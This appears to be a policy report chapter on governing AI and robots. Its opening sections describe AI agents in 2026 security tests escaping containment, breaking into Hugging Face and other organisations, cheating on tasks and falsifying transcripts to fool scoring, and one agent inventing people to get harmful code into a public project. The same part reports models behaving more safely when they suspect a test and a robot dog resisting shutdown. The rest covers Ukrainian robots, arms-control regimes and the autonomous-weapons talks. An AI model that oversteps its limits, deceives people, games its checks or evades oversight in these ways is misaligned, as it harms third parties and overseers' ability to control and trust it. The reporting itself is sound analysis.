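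Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Alt found signs of such suspicion in 6 per cent of the hazardous trials that used step-by-step control and showed the model's reasoning. Across all settings, DeepSeek's model acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the trials in which it seemed to suspect a test and 39 per cent of the others. If that pattern holds more widely, robots in ordinary use will act less safely than the tests suggest.

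A laboratory test starts with a dangerous situation, so it can't measure how often one arises. Suppose 100,000 household robots each do 20 tasks a day and carry out half of the dangerous instructions they receive. They would cause one harmful act a day if one task in a million is dangerous, and a hundred if one in ten thousand is. Laboratories can estimate the share of dangerous instructions that robots carry out, but how often robots receive such instructions has to be estimated from records of robots at work. Even those records would be a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because an attacker chooses when to send the dangerous instruction and how many robots receive it.

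## Observed cases of AI agents and robots acting against people

In the summer of 2026, two AI companies and a British government institute reported that AI agents had acted against real people or organisations without anyone telling them to. The agents were taking part in security tests, and the test environments failed to contain them. The robots that made news that year were fighting in Ukraine, and people were steering most of them.

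### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they obtained some private data and several sets of credentials.

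OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. They divided up the work, and one agent gave others hundreds of assignments.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Most had already obtained the answers by cheating, but they expected the scoring software to check how they had done so. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The software did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack did not improve their scores.

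OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the managers handling a related security problem in early July did not realise how serious this was, and testing resumed. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it. The company had told the police but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI began stopping the test on 19 July, after a security alert, and admitted its involvement two days later. It then paused some of its training and extended its monitoring to cover tests like this one. After the most severe alerts, staff should now halt the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

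METR's investigation is the most independent account available, but its three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### Break-ins during other tests

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, its Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic initially reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins. In the most serious incident, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, malware that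 a model had put online ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review and began notifying the organisations four days later.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, found a similar problem in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to support its request. The project's human maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. A security alert revealed the behaviour after about three days, and staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI informed the project's hosting platform and contacted others affected.

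In Anthropic's report, about one run in 23,500 led to a break-in, while in AISI's about one in 12 involved unsanctioned action. But AISI also counted failed attempts, and it had deliberately given its agents internet access. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten AISI runs with unsanctioned action, about a fifth of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for one of its 35, and the other five models for none of their 44. These figures don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because the developers' usual safeguards were switched off.

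### Faulty tests or misaligned agents

Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor left a connection open. A model that believed it was in a simulation would have had no reason to think it was attacking anybody.

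OpenAI's incident also involved serious security failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. In later tests, the instructions and software from its public product made such attacks up to 100 times less likely.

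The agents also did not seem hostile. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

But bad test design doesn't fully explain these incidents. In all four runs of Anthropic's most serious incident, the model recognised that the system was real and carried on. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. AISI had mistakenly led some agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules, but others broke the rules even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

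The two explanations are compatible, since poor security explains how the agents could reach real systems and misalignment explains why some continued when they had reason to stop. Anthropic's reading is persuasive for the incidents in which the model took its targets to be part of the exercise, but much less so for the Hugging Face incident, where the agents had to defeat the controls meant to contain them.

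Some of the agents that found the shared messages at OpenAI refused to take part, and the newest of the three Anthropic models stopped once it concluded that its target was real. This may mean training is improving, though Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

### The Medicare case and notification across borders

In a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access on 18 June 2026. OpenAI, a US company, became aware of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access. A parliamentary hearing followed in October.

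At least six weeks of that delay came before OpenAI knew about the problem. The company then took between ten days and almost six weeks to tell the government. A rule requiring notification within three days of discovery would have shortened only the second delay, and shortening the first would have required better monitoring. A three-day deadline can be met, since Anthropic took that long to start notifying the organisations that its models had breached. A developer might need more time to establish exactly what an agent had done, but it could send a brief warning first and the details later.

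The United States could impose such a duty on OpenAI by itself, and Australia could impose one on companies that do business there. An international agreement would add a common deadline for developers everywhere and an office in each country to receive the warnings. It could also reduce the risk of blaming the wrong party. Hugging Face publicly reported an attack five days before it learned whose agents were responsible. A government in that position might suspect a hostile state, which is one reason for an incident channel like the one the United States and China have announced.

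### Robots in Ukraine

In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukrainian forces had, for the first time in the war, taken an enemy position using only ground robots and drones. He added that the Russians had surrendered and that Ukraine had lost nobody. Experts quoted in The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) said the statement was mainly a public relations move.

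The operation Zelensky described was probably not new. According to dev.ua's *The world's first robotic assault*, Ukraine's Third Assault Corps says one of its units carried it out in the summer of 2025. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (2025) reported such an operation that July. But 404 Media linked Zelensky's speech to a different attack.

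According to the corps, infantry had twice failed to take a fortified dugout. A ground robot carrying explosives then blew up the entrance, and a second robot stopped outside. The survivors held up a cardboard sign to the cameras saying they were surrendering. Drones led two prisoners to the Ukrainian lines, and infantry occupied the position 15 to 20 minutes later.

In January 2026, three Russian soldiers surrendered to a single armed ground robot. Litnarovych describes the machine as "remotely operated", although the article's headline, *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers*, gives a different impression. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls it "remotely piloted".

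Most ground robots in the war in Ukraine depend on an operator, and their autonomy tends to be limited to particular tasks, such as identifying and highlighting enemy positions, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026). UNITED24 Media reported that after an assault in which no soldiers entered the battlefield, the Ukrainian unit responsible stressed that dozens of planners, operators, engineers and others had been involved.

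Armies have a reason to give robots more autonomy, because an enemy can jam a radio link, and a cable can break and limits how far a robot can go. Later in 2026, a Ukrainian robot drove nearly 20 kilometres without an operator intervening, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot*. Soldiers had scanned the route with a laser beforehand. *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) reports a longer journey, which the manufacturer says was the first of its kind. In both cases the AI was driving, which is different from choosing whom to attack.

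An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. According to Voice of America, a Red Cross official says such weapons already exist, and states are discussing rules for them. But the reported surrenders in Ukraine are not evidence of autonomous weapons, because people were directing the robots.

### Which kind of conflict each case was

| Case | Kind of conflict | Reason |
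|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Limited loss of control | The agents acted against their instructions for days, but OpenAI could still stop them |
| Anthropic's tests | Mostly accident | The models generally took real systems for part of an exercise |
| AISI's tests | Limited loss of control | An agent deceived people to complete its task, but staff could still stop it |
| Medicare | Accident or limited loss of control | It depends on whether the agent had got round controls or found an open path |
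| Ukrainian ground robots | None of the four | Soldiers used their own robots against enemy soldiers |

The robots in Ukraine were weapons in a war between two groups of people, and none of these cases involved a hijacking.

The agents were trying to complete tasks that people had given them, so they were not at war with people either. People had no dispute with them that a bargain could have settled. A correctly designed test would have removed the main reason for the attack on Hugging Face.

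The cases still matter for loss of control because an agent can escape supervision without hostile aims. At OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This supports Goldstein's argument that power helps with almost any goal. The agents also cooperated without a common government, which partly answers the objection that separate AI systems could not act together. They did not cooperate very well, since they sometimes disrupted each other's work and a few tried to stop the attack.

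Supervision also depends on reliable records. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated to try to fool the scoring software. More extensive tampering could make it hard to find out what an agent had done. In the documented cases, people could still shut the agents down once they noticed a problem. A more serious loss of control would involve agents that stayed hidden longer or copied themselves somewhere their developers could not reach.

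### The lack of shared incident data

No comparable case involving a robot outside a laboratory appears to be public. The closest is Palisade's robot dog, which resisted shutdown in an experiment. The lack of public cases may be because few robots run on general-purpose models, and it is weak evidence that robots are safe. The victims of break-ins by Anthropic's models didn't notice them, and the break-ins became public only because the company searched its records. A robot maker that never made such a search might not know about similar incidents.

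The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor that links news articles to short AI-written summaries. It includes the break-ins by Anthropic's models, under the title *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). But its entry *Ukrainian AI Robots Capture Enemy Position Without Infantry* (2026) says that robots captured the position "autonomously", which conflicts with RAND's account of how such machines work. The entry also attributes more than 22,000 missions to "AI systems", although most ground robots still had human operators. A count of autonomous attacks based on these entries would therefore be wrong.

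News reports also leave out much of what a regulator would need to know. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether an agent tried to deceive people, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. A full investigation could take weeks or months and would require extensive access to the developer's records.

That access currently depends on the developer's goodwill. METR acknowledges that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions while drafting and editing its report, though it stands by its conclusions. Investigators with a legal right to see the records would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

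## Case studies: what earlier arms-control and safety regimes achieved

Inspectors of nuclear and chemical plants have legal access that investigators of AI incidents lack. Their record is the main evidence of how international rules for dangerous technologies work in practice. Researchers compare several of these regimes to learn why each succeeded or failed, and whether the same conditions hold for AI and robots.

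Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, did this for five arrangements that cover technologies with both civil and military uses.

| Arrangement | Purpose | How members check compliance | How it takes decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Promote civil nuclear energy and keep it out of weapons | International inspectors | A 35-member board, mostly by majority |
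| START treaties | Cut American and Russian strategic nuclear arsenals | Each other's inspectors, satellites, data exchanges | Both governments must agree |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Abolish chemical weapons | International inspectors, sometimes at short notice | A 41-member council, usually by two-thirds |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Abolish biological weapons | Annual reports that governments write themselves | Consensus |
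| Wassenaar Arrangement | Coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods | Exchange of information on sales and refusals | Consensus |

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a treaty, so its effect is hard to measure. The sample is also skewed because it includes only arrangements that states accepted. If states mostly give up weapons they don't much want, good compliance may be weak evidence that the treaty worked.

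### Nuclear safeguards

IAEA inspectors review a country's accounts of its nuclear material, examine the design of its plants and visit the sites, as Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) explains. As in an audit, if a plant received 100 kilograms of uranium and can account for only 92, someone must explain the other eight. In one year, inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities and drew conclusions about 179 states, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

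In the early 1960s, President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear-armed states could grow enormously within a decade. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) points out that there are nine today instead of dozens. Inspections don't fully explain this, because the superpowers also restrained their allies and promised to protect them. Some critics think the IAEA's promotion of civil nuclear technology led countries to build bombs they would not otherwise have built. A treaty that rewarded its members with advanced AI would carry a similar risk.

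Iran is the agency's hardest case. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002, before inspectors had found it. Inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, and the agency's board reported it to the UN Security Council because the agency cannot punish states itself. After years of sanctions and talks, Iran accepted limits and closer inspection in a 2015 deal. Verification worked, and inspectors were still finding that Iran complied in 2018, but this did not stop a new US president from withdrawing from his predecessor's deal. Iran began to exceed the limits as American sanctions tightened.

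Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA estimated that Iran then held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent; a bomb needs about 90 per cent. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the attacks prevented the visit. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. By November 2026, after a second war, inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power station, and the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This doesn't prove that Iran has a bomb, but it shows a risk of deterrence through sabotage, since the strikes damaged plants and outsiders lost track of the material.

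### Two rivals inspecting each other

The United States and Russia verified the START treaties themselves, without an international agency. Under the first treaty, each country's inspectors stayed around the clock at some of the other's facilities and checked every vehicle large enough to hide a missile. New START, which took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, relied on periodic visits and data exchanges. A joint commission helped settle disputes over the first treaty, and the United States did not formally accuse Russia of violating New START until 2023.

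New START was already failing before it expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. President Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year, but President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026). Six months after the treaty expired, the American and Russian governments were not discussing a replacement, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from Russian state media, reports that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November that nuclear risks should fall,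 but such an agreement is much weaker than a limit that inspectors can check.

Trager writes that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". START is a partial exception because it limited the two strongest nuclear states, though it limited them equally. It needed only two parties to work, as Barrett's theory would predict. Either party could also end it over an unrelated dispute, and a US-China agreement on AI would have the same weakness.

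### Chemical weapons inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit chemical plants and watch governments destroy their weapons. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another at 12 hours' notice. The accused state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. No government used this power in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a government would be embarrassed if it accused another and inspectors found nothing.

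The main achievement of the Chemical Weapons Convention is disarmament. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared up to then, but members can leave weapons undeclared. When Syria joined in 2013, it listed 26 sites, and the OPCW came to suspect about 100 more. President Assad's forces went on using poison gas, while Russia protected him with its veto in the Security Council. In 2021, OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member.

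Inspectors had rightly suspected Syria for years but could do little about it. The sites opened only after rebels overthrew Assad in 2024. In May 2026, the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of hidden chemical bombs and rockets, and in July it restored Syria's vote, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The new government has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents. In August, inspectors confirmed that 42 aerial bombs had been destroyed, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

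Individual governments have therefore imposed their own penalties. In July 2026, Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the nerve agent Novichok and the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). Such penalties can work without the Security Council, but they hurt a large country much less than a small one.

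### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and now has 189 members. It has no inspectors. Governments are supposed to report each year on their laboratories and on disease outbreaks, and a three-person support unit handles the paperwork.

The Soviet Union ran the largest known secret biological weapons programme while it was a member of the Biological Weapons Convention. From 1973 to 1991, its Biopreparat organisation employed more than 50,000 people, stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some agents for use on intercontinental missiles. Other countries learned how large the programme was only when two of its senior scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992.

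In 2001, the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Wasil and colleagues, it objected that inspectors might expose companies' secrets and that a country could still hide weapons work in undeclared laboratories. Both can be true, because a visit can reveal a drug company's secrets without detecting weapons work that a government does elsewhere. Inspections of AI laboratories could run into the same problems.

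Trager offers a more political explanation of why only the chemical ban has inspectors: states thought chemical weapons were more useful in battle than biological ones, so cheating mattered more. He adds that both bans were fairly easy to agree on because powerful countries had better weapons. This is discouraging for AI, because the more useful governments expect it to be, the stricter the inspections they would need from their rivals, and the less they would want inspectors in their own laboratories.

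A ban without inspectors may still do some good. Trager notes that only Syria has recently claimed to have biological weapons, and that no scientist could openly admit to working on them. But this is weak evidence that the ban works, because people would also stay silent if it had only driven the work underground. And because no inspectorate exists to investigate accusations, an innocent country has no good way to clear its name. In April 2026, the Russian official Dmitri Medvedev accused the United States and NATO of running more than 300 suspicious laboratories but offered no documented evidence, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques : l'OTAN manque de transparence selon Dmitri Medvedev* (2026).

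Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are still negotiating over verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that after a session in August 2026, their working group had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for a 2027 conference.

Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement would need strong verification. Their cases support this, but in both Iran and the Soviet Union the crucial information came from people who opposed or had left the government rather than from routine inspection. Protecting whistleblowers in AI companies might therefore be nearly as useful as having a team of inspectors.

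### Export controls by consensus

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, agree on two lists of goods whose export each member should control. But each member decides how to apply the lists, any member can block a change, and the group cannot expel anyone. Since invading Ukraine, Russia has obstructed updates, so other members have had to coordinate new controls outside the arrangement. A more basic problem for controlling robots is that China, the main maker of humanoid robots, is not a member.

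### Civil aviation

States agree much more easily when they all want the same thing, as they do in aviation safety. Under a 1944 convention, they set common standards for aircraft, pilots and airports through the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. A state that can't or won't meet a standard has to tell the others. The organisation cannot ground an airline, but countries can close their airspace to airlines they consider unsafe, and the European Union publishes a list of those it bans. An airline with poor safety can therefore lose routes as well as its passengers' confidence.

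When an airliner crashes, the country where it came down normally leads the investigation. Countries that designed, built, registered or operated the aircraft can take part. Investigators aim only to prevent another accident, not to assign blame, so witnesses have less reason to keep quiet. Flight recorders preserve evidence, and other airlines learn from the findings.

The system failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software reacted to faulty sensor readings by pushing the nose down. The American regulator had left much of the safety checking to Boeing, and other countries had largely relied on American approval. Sharing approvals saves work, but it also spreads one regulator's mistakes to other countries. After the second crash, countries grounded the aircraft within days, without waiting for a vote.

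The aviation safety model would suit robot accidents, which makers also want to avoid. But an airliner needs permission every time it flies to another country, whereas a household robot crosses the border once. The model would do less for loss of control. Crashes are much harder to miss than the break-ins by Anthropic's models, and airlines gain little from hiding a safety problem, while a laboratory racing a rival might gain a lot. AI developers could at least decide in advance which events they must report. Hatz (2025) found this recommendation in her review of 43 works, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

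### What inspectors could count

The table compares the materials these regimes cover with those needed for AI and robots. Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model.

| | What is scarce | What inspectors can count | How civil and military uses divide | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium | Enriched material and the plants that make it | Kilograms and level of enrichment | Partly by enrichment: low for most power stations, about 90 per cent for bombs | Mostly states and closely regulated companies |
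| Chemical agents | Finished weapons, but not most ingredients | Declared weapons and output of listed chemicals | By purpose and quantity, since industry uses some of the same chemicals | States own the weapons, companies the ingredients |
| AI chips | The most advanced chips and the factories that make them | Chips made, sold and installed | Hardly at all | Mostly private companies |
| Model weights | Nothing, once someone has released a copy | Known copies only | Hardly at all | Companies, or anyone who downloads an open model |
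| General-purpose robots | Some precision parts | Bodies, but not easily the software in them | By software and attachments more than by body | Makers, businesses and households |

Chips are the closest match to uranium because few factories can make the best ones. But a smuggled chip does not give off radiation that a detector can pick up, as uranium does. Enrichment levels help distinguish civilian uranium from weapons material, but no similar measure distinguishes a chip used to design medicines from one used to plan an attack. Model weights are the worst match because nobody can count the copies of a model that anyone can download, whereas before the war the IAEA could estimate Iran's stock of enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram.

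Robots fall between hardware that inspectors can count and software that is easy to copy. Trager makes a similar point about autonomous weapons, where building the hardware for a large swarm takes the resources of a major actor but the software spreads by copying. Inspectors could count robots much more easily at the factory than in people's homes. They would then know how many machines a hijacker might reach, but not what the machines would do after the next software update.

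### The argument over the nuclear analogy

Critics of the comparison with nuclear weapons say that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. It consists largely of software, private companies lead its development, and it changes faster than institutions can adapt. Governments also disagree about its dangers, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima left little doubt about the dangers of nuclear weapons.

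Private ownership is the weakest of these objections, since OPCW inspectors already visit private chemical plants. The objection that models are easy to copy is much stronger, because someone who steals a model, unlike someone who steals a bomb, can leave the original in place and make a thousand more copies.

Hatz replies that the analogy can be useful even though the technologies differ, because it offers warnings and concepts for thinking about rivalry, such as deterrence. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear materials and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve America's lead and refused. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. A plan that froze one country's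 lead in AI would probably meet the same refusal. Soviet spies also got into the wartime bomb project, so a leading AI laboratory shouldn't count on secrecy to give it time for safety work at the end of development.

Hatz's third reason is that ambitious proposals from the past make similar ones thinkable now. She is right about all three uses of the analogy, but they support a narrower claim than many enthusiasts make. If the analogy is useful even where the technologies differ, its usefulness is not evidence that an IAEA for AI would work. That depends on whether there is something inspectors could count, and some of the studies she reviews argue that they could count chips.

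### One central body or several

Trade has one dominant institution, the World Trade Organization (WTO), while environmental policy is spread across hundreds of agreements. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the history of such regimes to ask which pattern would suit AI.

A central body has more influence and avoids contradictions between treaties. The Montreal Protocol, for example, encouraged industry to replace ozone-damaging gases with HFCs, which worked against climate policy because they warm the planet. Governments took decades to amend the treaty. One body is also cheaper to deal with, which matters most to poor countries and charities that can't send experts to every meeting. A central body also makes it harder for powerful states to move a subject to whichever forum suits them, as rich countries did when they shifted talks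 on patents and copyright from one UN body to another and then to the WTO.

Large institutions are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. Talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a 38 per cent cut. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and if it fails, the whole regime fails with it. Wide membership tends to weaken the rules as well. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and the United States later left anyway.

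Several bodies can sometimes grow into one. The WTO absorbed a patchwork of earlier trade agreements, but this took decades, and AI may develop too quickly for such a slow process. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a good central body would be better than a patchwork, but a badly designed one could be worse because it would block its own replacement. They recommended watching whether the existing bodies cooperated before building a new one. That was reasonable in 2020, but waiting seems riskier now that AI agents have broken into other companies' systems.

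The best form of governance could also differ between kinds of conflict. Robot safety standards, like those for aircraft, work better the more countries adopt them, and a weak first version does little harm. Limits on the most powerful AI systems need agreement only from the few states able to build them, but must be strict from the start. If one organisation handled both the standards and the limits, every member would have a say over limits that only a few would have to follow.

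## The negotiating record on autonomous weapons

For more than a decade, states have discussed autonomous weapons in a forum where every member has a veto. The talks are the longest-running attempt to write international rules for machines that can harm people. They have produced an agreed description of the weapons and a list of principles, but no new law.

Much of the early pressure came from Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who reported to the UN on unlawful killings. In 2013, he asked governments to stop testing, producing and using "lethal autonomous robotics" until they had agreed on rules. He accepted that such machines might sometimes spare civilians whom frightened or vengeful soldiers would shoot. But he doubted that they could make the judgements the laws of war require, and he feared that governments would go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers were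 at risk. He also thought it wrong in itself for a machine to decide that a person should die.

Later that year, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to take up the subject. States add a protocol to this 1980 treaty for each kind of weapon, such as mines or blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. Members held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

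### How one state can block a text

The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a text. Supporters of a proposal therefore have to give the last objector what it asks for or get no agreement. A state can also obstruct the talks without opposing the proposal itself. At the Review Conference of November 2026, members could not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

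The CCW's newest protocol, on explosives left behind after a war, dates from 2003. Its most encouraging precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned them before any army had used them in battle and which 111 states have joined. But few armies had much use for them, while many want autonomous weapons that keep working when an enemy jams the radio link.

Consensus keeps the main military powers in the negotiations. At a September 2026 preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, India and Japan said they valued the CCW because it includes those powers. Singapore said that binding rules would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building autonomous weapons stayed out.

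### The two-tier approach

Most states that want a treaty favour a two-tier approach that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The Red Cross's version would ban those whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people directly. States could use the others within limits, for instance on where a weapon operates, for how long and against what. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles would probably be regulated, but a drone that searches a valley for anyone carrying a rifle would be banned, because the person with the rifle might be a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender.

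Governments mean different things by "two tiers". At the September meeting, France said that the experts' report confirmed the two-tier approach, while Cuba complained that the report left it out. The first tier could add new bans, as the Red Cross wants. Or it could list only weapons that nobody can use lawfully today, which would clarify existing law but ban nothing new, so a state can endorse two tiers and still reject every new prohibition.

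### What turns on the wording

Campaigners have long demanded "meaningful human control". Suppose software proposes a target every ten seconds and an operator presses a button to approve each one. The operator is formally in control but has no time to check the targets. Critics could cite the word "meaningful" to argue that this is not enough, which is why some governments resist the word.

Negotiators tried a softer phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Its supporters included Germany, Brazil, the United Kingdom and the Red Cross, though Austria and Belgium still preferred "meaningful", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Israel, Russia and the United States opposed even the softer phrase. Russia called it subjective, and the United States said it was a new term and not a requirement of existing law. In September the experts settled on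 "control and human judgment". Italy described this as something a person may exercise directly or indirectly, so a commander who set a weapon's limits hours before an attack might meet the standard.

The definition of an autonomous weapon also matters, because the rules don't apply to weapons outside it. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the experts' working draft, described a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The final version excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. A guided missile fired at a chosen tank is therefore not an autonomous weapon, and neither are the remotely steered robots in Ukraine. A weapon with an operator who presses a button would probably fall outside the definition too, even if the software did nearly all the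 choosing.

States also disagreed about whether weapons had to be predictable. Such a requirement might prevent armies from using a neural network whose failures its makers could not foresee. Brazil complained that the final report no longer mentioned reliability, predictability and traceability, or recognised a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

### The case for and against binding rules

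The United States argued in a working paper of 4 November 2026 that a non-binding document would be best, because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. The United States also said that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

The need for flexibility is a good reason to keep technical details out of a treaty, but a short ban on targeting people would not need frequent revision. Switzerland suggested combining binding and non-binding parts, which would address much of the American concern. The claim about civilians may well be true of some weapons, and a two-tier treaty would allow many of them.

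Russia says that humanitarian law already applies in full to autonomous weapons and that it sees no convincing case for further restrictions. It accepts that humans must control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. Other governments would then have no common standard for judging whether Russia was keeping its own weapons under human control. Israel has argued in earlier sessions that existing law is enough and that autonomy can make attacks more precise.

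Supporters of a treaty answer that general principles leave too much room for interpretation. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches", and New Zealand wants common obligations that last. The Red Cross doubts that users can obey the rules protecting civilians if they cannot predict what a weapon will hit. Voice of America reported that the Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General renewed their appeal for new limits in August 2026, and that a UN spokeswoman warned that machines were close to attacking people autonomously. The UN's human rights office says that unless states ban weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

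The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) wanted states to start negotiating a protocol immediately, with a one-year deadline. It dismissed any mandate for less than a protocol as a waste of money.

India and China took positions in between. India called the experts' text a careful balance, asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology. China said it supported further rules within the CCW and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept.

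### From the September text to the November conference

The expert group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report says that a responsible chain of human command must direct autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible for their use. It says users should suitably limit the kinds of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and that people should be able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible. It also says states should guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too readily.

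These are sensible precautions, and the United States and Russia both accepted them. But the report is not binding, and the Red Cross observed that the group had mostly restated general principles because it could not agree on what to ban or restrict. Austria said that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

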